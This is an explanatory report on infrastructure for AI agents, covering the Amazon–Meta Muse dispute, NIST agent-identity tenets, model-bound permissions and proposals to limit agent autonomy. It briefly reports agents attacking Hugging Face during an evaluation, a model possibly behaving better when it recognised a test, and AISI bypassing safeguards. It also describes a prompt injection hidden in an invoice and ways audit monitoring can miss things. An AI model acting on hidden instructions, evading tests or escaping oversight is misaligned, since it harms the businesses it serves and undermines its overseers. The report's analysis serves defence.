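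At launch, before Amazon blocked Muse, Meta said that the AI model never sees a user's password, which is stored separately. According to Meta, a second agent, Sentinel, must approve everything Muse sends to the internet and inserts the real password only at that point. Meta also said that Muse asks the user before it buys anything. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) found no independent check of Meta's description by 22 September, and no published evidence for Amazon's suspicion that the stored credentials were a security risk. Even if Meta's description is accurate, Amazon can still object to Meta storing its customers' passwords.

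Meta and Amazon don't seem to disagree about identification. Meta wrote in an engineering post that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". This made robots.txt useless against Muse, because websites use that file to tell automated visitors, by name, which pages to avoid. On 22 September Amazon's file listed 99 agents that should stay out of the entire site, but Meta had published no name for Muse that Amazon could add. Amazon recognised Muse anyway and hasn't explained how, and a small shop might not be able to do the same.

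The law didn't give Amazon a clear way to refuse the agent either. A 2016 ruling, described in Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform* (2026), lets a website revoke another company's access even if users have shared their passwords with it. Amazon relied on this ruling against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent, and won a temporary ban in March 2026, but a federal appeals court overturned the ban on 4 August. The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* (2026) explains that the court found the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's site because Comet runs on the user's own computer. Muse runs in the cloud, and the court left open whether an AI company with more control over its agent would count as accessing the site. Amazon therefore enforced its terms of use, which bind its own customers but not Meta.

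The Perplexity case also shows why developers may avoid identifying their agents. Perplexity chose not to send a label that would have told Amazon when its agent was active and allowed Amazon to block it. As long as identification mainly helps shops refuse agents, developers who identify their agents lose business to those who don't. There is also a technical problem, though it is easier to solve. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a line of text in each request, which an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine compares to asking people to state their name at a door that nobody is watching. Any program can omit or copy that line.

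Better identification would have made the dispute clearer but probably wouldn't have prevented it, because Amazon also has money at stake. It earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, much of which depends on people looking at its pages, and it has its own shopping agents. The two companies have since discussed a deal. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) names advertising and search results as the main issues. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has agreed to let Muse make purchases.

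Amazon's block on Muse shows that a large platform can quickly withdraw access, even from a popular agent. More than 10 million people had set up Muse by October, and the block was still in place in late November. But Amazon acted 12 days after Muse's launch, when few Amazon customers were buying through outside agents, so it gave up little business. Blocking agents would be much more expensive for a shop that received half its orders from them.

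### What becomes permanent?

People who want to wait worry that companies will make agents indispensable before the agents work well. Widder and Hicks argue in *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, an essay for Harvard's Ash Center, that technology companies often do this on purpose. The companies build a product into existing infrastructure and working habits, often prematurely, to secure a place for it later. IBM, for instance, rearranged offices to suit its computers. The further such integration goes, the harder it is to undo, so even a poor technology has a better chance of lasting.

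The essay is about generative AI in general, and its historical examples don't show how often this happens. It also mentions the metaverse and virtual-reality goggles, which their promoters tried hard but failed to make indispensable. The mechanism is still plausible for agents. If thousands of shops build their systems around keys that never expire, a later protocol that rejects those keys will break all their connections at once. The maintainers may then keep accepting the old keys for years, and each stronger successor will inherit them.

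Waiting can also make a bad convention permanent, because people use agents even when proper infrastructure is missing, usually by giving the agent their own login. Before agents, budgeting apps such as Mint, which launched in 2007, asked customers for their bank passwords and logged in as them, because most banks offered no other way to share the data. Millions of people came to rely on such apps. The European Union didn't require these companies to identify themselves to banks until 2019. The US consumer finance regulator finished a rule on data sharing in 2024, then reopened it the following year.

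Agents may be at a similar stage. NIST has described employees who give agents their passwords, and Meta plans to connect Muse to the password manager 1Password so that Muse can use people's existing logins. Meta's separate storage makes this safer than pasting a password into a chat, but the website still can't distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's or cancel the agent's access without affecting the customer's.

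An improvised practice, such as sharing passwords, may be even harder to correct than a flawed protocol because nobody maintains it. If MCP has a flaw, its maintainers can publish a new version. This is a reason to build identity systems early, while vendors can still change their agents cheaply. The case for building early is weaker for some other infrastructure. A new payment method, for example, can make people dependent on it without replacing a dangerous workaround.

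A deal between Amazon and Meta could set a convention. The two companies could afford to build a private connection for Muse, but according to the piece in Infosecurity Magazine, if each platform sets its own rules, developers will have to build a separate connection for every platform their agents use. Small developers might not be able to afford that, and their agents would probably keep using their users' logins.

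## Which parts could be built now, and which could wait?

Refusing to build anything would leave agents using borrowed logins, while building everything at once would give later, stronger agents every new connection and payment method. Between these extremes, people could build only the protective parts for now, make permissions expire when the model changes, keep agents out of certain fields, restrict who may use them, or refuse to build whatever lets them run without human control.

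### Protective parts first

NIST published ten design tenets for agent identity on 27 October 2026 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Booth wrote the paper with two NIST colleagues and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE. According to Biometric Update, more than 600 responses to an earlier NIST paper helped shape the tenets.

Under the tenets, each agent has its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for, and investigators can trace it to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. People step in when the stakes rise. The agent doesn't decide what it is allowed to do, and its actions go into a record it can't alter.

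The tenets are meant to work together. In a "confused deputy" attack, someone without authority tricks a program that has authority into acting for them. For example, a fraudster might hide an instruction in an invoice, telling the building-supplies company's agent to change a supplier's bank details. The agent may well try to make the change. But the change will fail if the agent's credential covers only matching invoices to orders and an ordinary program with fixed rules checks each request against that credential.

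NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't yet meet every tenet. It plans to demonstrate all ten tenets with commercial products and then publish a practice guide. Until then, a company that wants to follow them all has no complete example from NIST to copy.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up after a meeting in May, also describes uneven progress. On agent infrastructure, it finds the most agreement about attribution, where developers increasingly give agents their own credentials. Tools for detecting and repairing harm are less mature. Monitoring mostly happens inside individual systems, so if an agent's mistake starts at one company and causes damage at another, each company may see only part of what happened.

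According to a companion report on managing agents, the chance to add meaningful controls can shrink substantially after deployment. This is a good argument for building the protective parts early. The repairs to email and routing support it, since they came decades late.

The protective parts that are furthest along tend to be the ones businesses want for commercial reasons. A shop needs to know whose agent it is dealing with before it can make a sale, but it gains much less from a shared system for undoing sales. A plan to build protective parts first could therefore deliver identity systems quickly and rollback systems late, unless somebody pays specifically for rollback.

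### Do trusted identities let more agents in?

An airline that turns agents away because it can't tell who is responsible for them will presumably accept them once it can. Identity systems would then end a delay in the use of agents that nobody planned. The people building these systems partly intend this. NIST describes the goal of its identity project as accelerating the adoption of agentic AI, and the Singapore Consensus counts worries about reliability and security among the main obstacles to adoption. A valid credential also doesn't make an agent competent, as McMullen points out.

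Infrastructure that makes each agent safer could still increase total damage if it also leads people to deploy many more agents. If identity and revocation cut the expected damage from each agent by 80%, for example, total damage would fall as long as the number of agents grew less than fivefold. Nobody has measured the reduction in damage or the growth in agents, and the reduction would shrink if stronger agents found ways around the safeguards.

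The effect of a new credential also depends on what it replaces. A narrow credential reduces what an agent can reach if the agent has been using an employee's password, but adds access if it had none before. A cautious builder could therefore use agent identity to replace shared passwords first, and only later to admit agents to services that have so far kept them out. In practice, the order may well be reversed, because new services bring in revenue and replacing passwords doesn't. NIST warned in August that early deployments were "prioritizing feature development and immediate value over security", as quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*.

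The same article describes a less obvious risk that agents may end up running the protective parts themselves. Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone built a trial system in which AI reads contracts and turns them into rules about who may access a network. The work takes an engineer several weeks and the agent a day. The companies try each set of rules in a dry run, have a person approve high-risk changes, introduce the rules gradually, and feed the system contradictory data to expose weaknesses. These checks are sensible, but a more capable agent that replaced this one would be able to write permissions as well as use them.

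### Permissions that lapse with the model

A narrower option is to keep a new model from automatically inheriting its predecessor's access. Each permission applies to one model, expires when the vendor replaces that model, and is restored only after new tests.

*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes much of the machinery for this. An agent carries a signed document that names its model, version and provider. A separate program checks that the running model matches the document. If the check fails, the agent immediately loses the right to take high-impact actions, and the system starts to revoke its credentials.

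Suppose a dental practice lets an agent order supplies for up to $500 at a time without approval, and the agent places about 40 orders a month. After a year without trouble, the vendor installs a new model overnight. If the permission stays in place when the model changes, the new model can spend $500 on an order the next morning. If the permission is tied to the old model, the payment service doesn't recognise the new one and the limit drops to zero. The agent can still fill a basket, but the receptionist has to approve the payment.

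The practice, or more likely the vendor, then tests the new model on simulated orders, some of which contain false invoices or hidden instructions. If the model makes no mistakes in n tests, the practice can be 95% confident that the model's failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Suppose the practice is willing to lose an average of $50 a month, and a failed order loses the full amount. The limit it can afford is then $50 divided by the expected number of failed orders a month, which is 40 times the failure rate.

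| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Affordable limit per order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | $0 |
| 50 | 5.8% | $21 |
| 100 | 3.0% | $42 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $126 |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | $501 |

After about 1,200 clean tests, the agent gets its $500 limit back. A computer could probably run that many simulated orders overnight. But the result is reliable only if the tests resemble the orders and tricks the agent will really face. It would also be misleading if the model behaved better because it recognised a test, as Claude Haiku 4.5 may have done.

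The calculation also assumes that failures are random and separate. A fraudster who finds a trick that works would repeat it, and with 40 orders at $500 each, the practice would lose $20,000 in a month. The practice therefore also needs a monthly cap, which should apply to its account and not to each agent, because agents can be copied in large numbers. Biometric Update reports that the Kantara Initiative's identity specialists also worry about this copying.

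This option reduces unused access more directly than any other, because the new model starts without its predecessor's permissions. It adds a little unused capability while a better model is being tested. If testing takes two weeks and a new model arrives every 73 days, the median gap in Epoch's data, the agent works under a reduced limit about 19% of the time. Many companies would be tempted to skip the tests. They could avoid the interruption by keeping the old model in service until the new one passes, but only if the vendor still offers it.

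It could also fail for practical reasons. A company has to know which model each agent runs on, and a TechRadar article was still recommending in December that companies list this along with each agent's owner and access. Some products choose a model automatically for each request, so the permission would have to cover every model they might choose. A vendor might also change the model without changing its name. And a person can't handle all the renewals, since software identities outnumber human ones by more than 50 to 1 in many large companies, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The vendor could run the tests once for all its customers, which would be much cheaper, but it would be judging its own product.

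### Does any standard require this?

It isn't clear that any current standard does. The Coalition for Secure AI wants agents with sensitive tasks to prove that they are running the approved code, but it lets each company decide whether to require the same proof for the model. The check is also meant mainly to catch an attacker who secretly replaces the approved model, so a vendor's own upgrade would arrive with a valid signature and pass. The guidance recommends that an agent keep the same identity throughout its life, with the model version on record. That record helps investigators, but a new model can keep the permissions given to the old one.

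The companion report to the Singapore Consensus recommends that model developers announce major changes, such as capability upgrades, and that companies using agents verify an agent's credentials again when its model changes. This verification establishes what the agent is, but it doesn't have to include new tests of how the agent behaves or a lower limit on the agent until it passes them.

In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) whether authorisation should change when an agent's context changes. The October tenets call for temporary access, so an old permission would eventually expire unless a system renewed it automatically. According to the National Law Review, the separate guidance on incidents advises organisations to assess the risks before deployment and to go ahead only when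 their leaders are satisfied. But that guidance is voluntary, and a dental practice would probably never read it.

A payment network or an insurer could write the requirement into its contracts without waiting for a standard. For instance, it could refuse to cover losses from a model that nobody had tested for the task.

### Limits by field

Under Acemoglu and Lensman's regulatory sandbox, agents would have to stay out of the more dangerous fields until a set date. Regulators could rank fields by how much an agent might destroy or lose before somebody notices and reverses the mistake. Agents could then make refundable bookings from the start, but would have to wait to prescribe medicine or control an electricity grid.

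A company can use a similar ranking internally. The Coalition for Secure AI sorts agents by how capable they are and how sensitive their work is. An agent that answers common questions from the public needs only a narrow, short-lived account and a basic log. One that handles finances or personal data gets a temporary identity, continuous checks and a person who approves important steps. Controls tighten as an agent becomes more capable or gains more access.

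The fixed end date suits agents less well than the economists' model does, because the model's estimated risk falls with each year without incident, while each stronger agent brings back some of the uncertainty. A date set five years ahead could arrive before anyone had tested that year's models. It would make more sense to open a field to agents when certain conditions hold, for example when banks can reverse an agent's payment within a day and the current model has passed tests for that kind of work.

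Keeping agents out of high-risk fields prevents them from accumulating access they don't use, but it also leaves people in those fields with no practice working with agents. A few supervised trials, for example in hospitals, would give them some.

Boundaries between fields are also easier to draw in a regulation than in a computer network. A bank might use an agent only for the seemingly harmless task of answering customers' letters, but the agent could run on the same network as the payment system. If it finds a forgotten credential there, the regulator's classification won't stop the agent from using it. Limits by field therefore require separate networks and credentials.

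### Limits by user

OpenAI limits who can use the most dangerous abilities of GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, names it as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, according to OpenAI's launch announcement. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities, and OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

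Giving defenders the model first is meant to let them find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. This uses some of the idle capability without giving it to everyone. Infrastructure could be introduced the same way. For instance, a payment network could first admit businesses with staff who can watch their agents.

Restricting who has access protects mainly against people with bad intentions. It does much less to prevent harm from agents that depart from their instructions, because trusted users' agents do this too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own evaluation, and any list of approved users would have included OpenAI. The restriction on the public version also depends on the model and its filters refusing the right requests, and AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested.

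McMullen reports that the United Arab Emirates requires every agent in its federal government to connect to a "control tower", which logs the agent's actions and reasoning so that people and other AI systems can audit them continuously. The country is already using agents in areas from tax auditing to customer support, without waiting for better safeguards, and wants to move half of federal services and operations to AI within two years.

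A central system gives the government a list of its agents, which many companies lack, and lets auditors look for the same fault in all of them at once. If the system can also cut off an agent's access, the government could withdraw a faulty model everywhere on the same day. However, McMullen describes only logging, which doesn't stop a bad payment, and treats it as a foundation for other controls, such as checking who is responsible for an agent and what it is authorised to do.

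The tower could also fail in other ways. Logged reasoning may not show how an agent reached a decision, and an auditing AI may miss the same things as the agent it audits, especially if both use the same model. An attacker who broke into the tower could learn a great deal about the whole government. The tower covers only federal agents, so it presumably wouldn't cover a citizen's personal agent that fills in a tax form. McMullen's article gives no figures on what the tower has caught. The UAE has already set up a company, TAMM Global, to license its government AI platform to other countries, so they could come to depend on it before there is much evidence of how well such oversight works.

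### Withholding autonomy

Some people want to hold back autonomy itself, as four Hugging Face researchers argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). They rank systems by how much a person still controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between a few paths, decides how to use tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, it writes and runs new code with no person in control.

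Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that the risks to people grow with each level of autonomy. An inaccurate answer from a chatbot misleads one reader, who can check it, but the same error in an agent can lead to a purchase, a deleted file or a message to a stranger before anybody sees it. They found no clear benefits that only full autonomy could bring, and they think systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks. Their example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. People compared different warning systems and realised there was no attack.

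Part of this argument is out of date. Coding agents now write and run new code all day, often without a user approving each step. Read literally, the paper's scale puts these agents close to the top level, and millions of people already use them. They usually work in a restricted environment, though, and the user can interrupt them. The paper's point that somebody should be able to overrule the agent from outside still applies.

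In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, instead draws the line at systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that the danger comes from this combination, because only systems with all three could replace people across the board and escape human control. A system that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly capable, but it is narrow and doesn't act alone. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre would allow many powerful tools like these.

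He proposes legally limiting computing power to 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running it. Developers of systems with all three properties would also be strictly liable for harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence. Less dangerous systems would face lighter rules.

Both proposals would affect infrastructure, though neither is mainly about it. An AI travel agent with a card that works only for tickets would probably be acceptable under Aguirre's categories, since it is narrow.

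A general agent with an account that let it rent its own servers and hire other agents would fall on the wrong side of his line. People who share these worries could therefore hold back hosting that an agent itself pays for, credentials it can renew without a person, and accounts that belong only to the agent.

One reply is that autonomy is too useful and too easy to add for anyone to prevent it. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise. AutoGPT later showed how little it takes to turn a language model into an agent. This is a serious problem for a ban on autonomous software, but less of one for limits on infrastructure. A hobbyist can write a program like AutoGPT at home but can't give it a bank account that other banks will accept.

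Another reply is that human control often means little in practice, because people asked to approve hundreds of actions stop checking them carefully (consent fatigue). @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* (in Japanese) describes an alternative that NIST has pointed to. A person carefully approves one "flight plan" that sets out what the agent may do, and the system stops the agent if it leaves the plan. This would keep much of what Mitchell and colleagues want without a person at every step, but a plan vague enough for open-ended work may also permit harm.

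Supporters of early building would add that withholding autonomy lets unused capability grow. This is true if developers keep improving models in the meantime. Aguirre's limits on computing power partly address this because they would also slow that improvement, but governments would have to enforce them.

### Who could delay what?

Events in 2026 give little reason to expect AI developers to hold back for long voluntarily. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls at the White House on 29 September, but it is voluntary, according to MercoPress. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month, but Engadget reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra had passed the UK's hardest cybersecurity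 test.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit how long a delay can be effective. The Singapore Consensus estimates that they are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability. So if OpenAI withholds a function from the public, others may be able to get something similar within a year from a model whose safeguards they can remove. The delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use it to repair their systems.

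Infrastructure is different because much of it depends on somebody else's agreement. A downloaded model can write its own tool connection, but it can't make a bank accept its payments. A large shop can also refuse an agent, as Amazon did with Muse.

| Component | Who could delay it alone | What limits the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tool connections | Nobody, since the formats are open and in wide use | Developers can write their own |
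| Access to one shop or bank | That shop or bank | Agents can pose as the customer |
| A payment method for agents | The payment network that would run it | Rival networks and customers' saved cards |
| A new model behind a company's agent | The company, if the vendor keeps the old model available | The vendor may withdraw the old model |
| A model's dangerous functions | The developer | Rivals and open-weight models |
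| Agents in public services | The government concerned | Citizens and contractors bring their own agents |
| General autonomy | Nobody | It would take enforceable rules in several countries |

Organisations that control money or accounts can delay more reliably than those that write software, because others can copy or replace software. But a bank that refuses agents may lose customers to one that accepts them, and some who stay will give agents their passwords anyway. The bank would lose less by admitting agents on conditions, for example that they identify themselves, state which model they run on and accept a lower limit after an upgrade. Developers have a reason to accept such conditions if the alternative is no access. A large bank could probably impose them alone while few of its customers rely on agents, but a small one might need its payment network to impose them on everyone.
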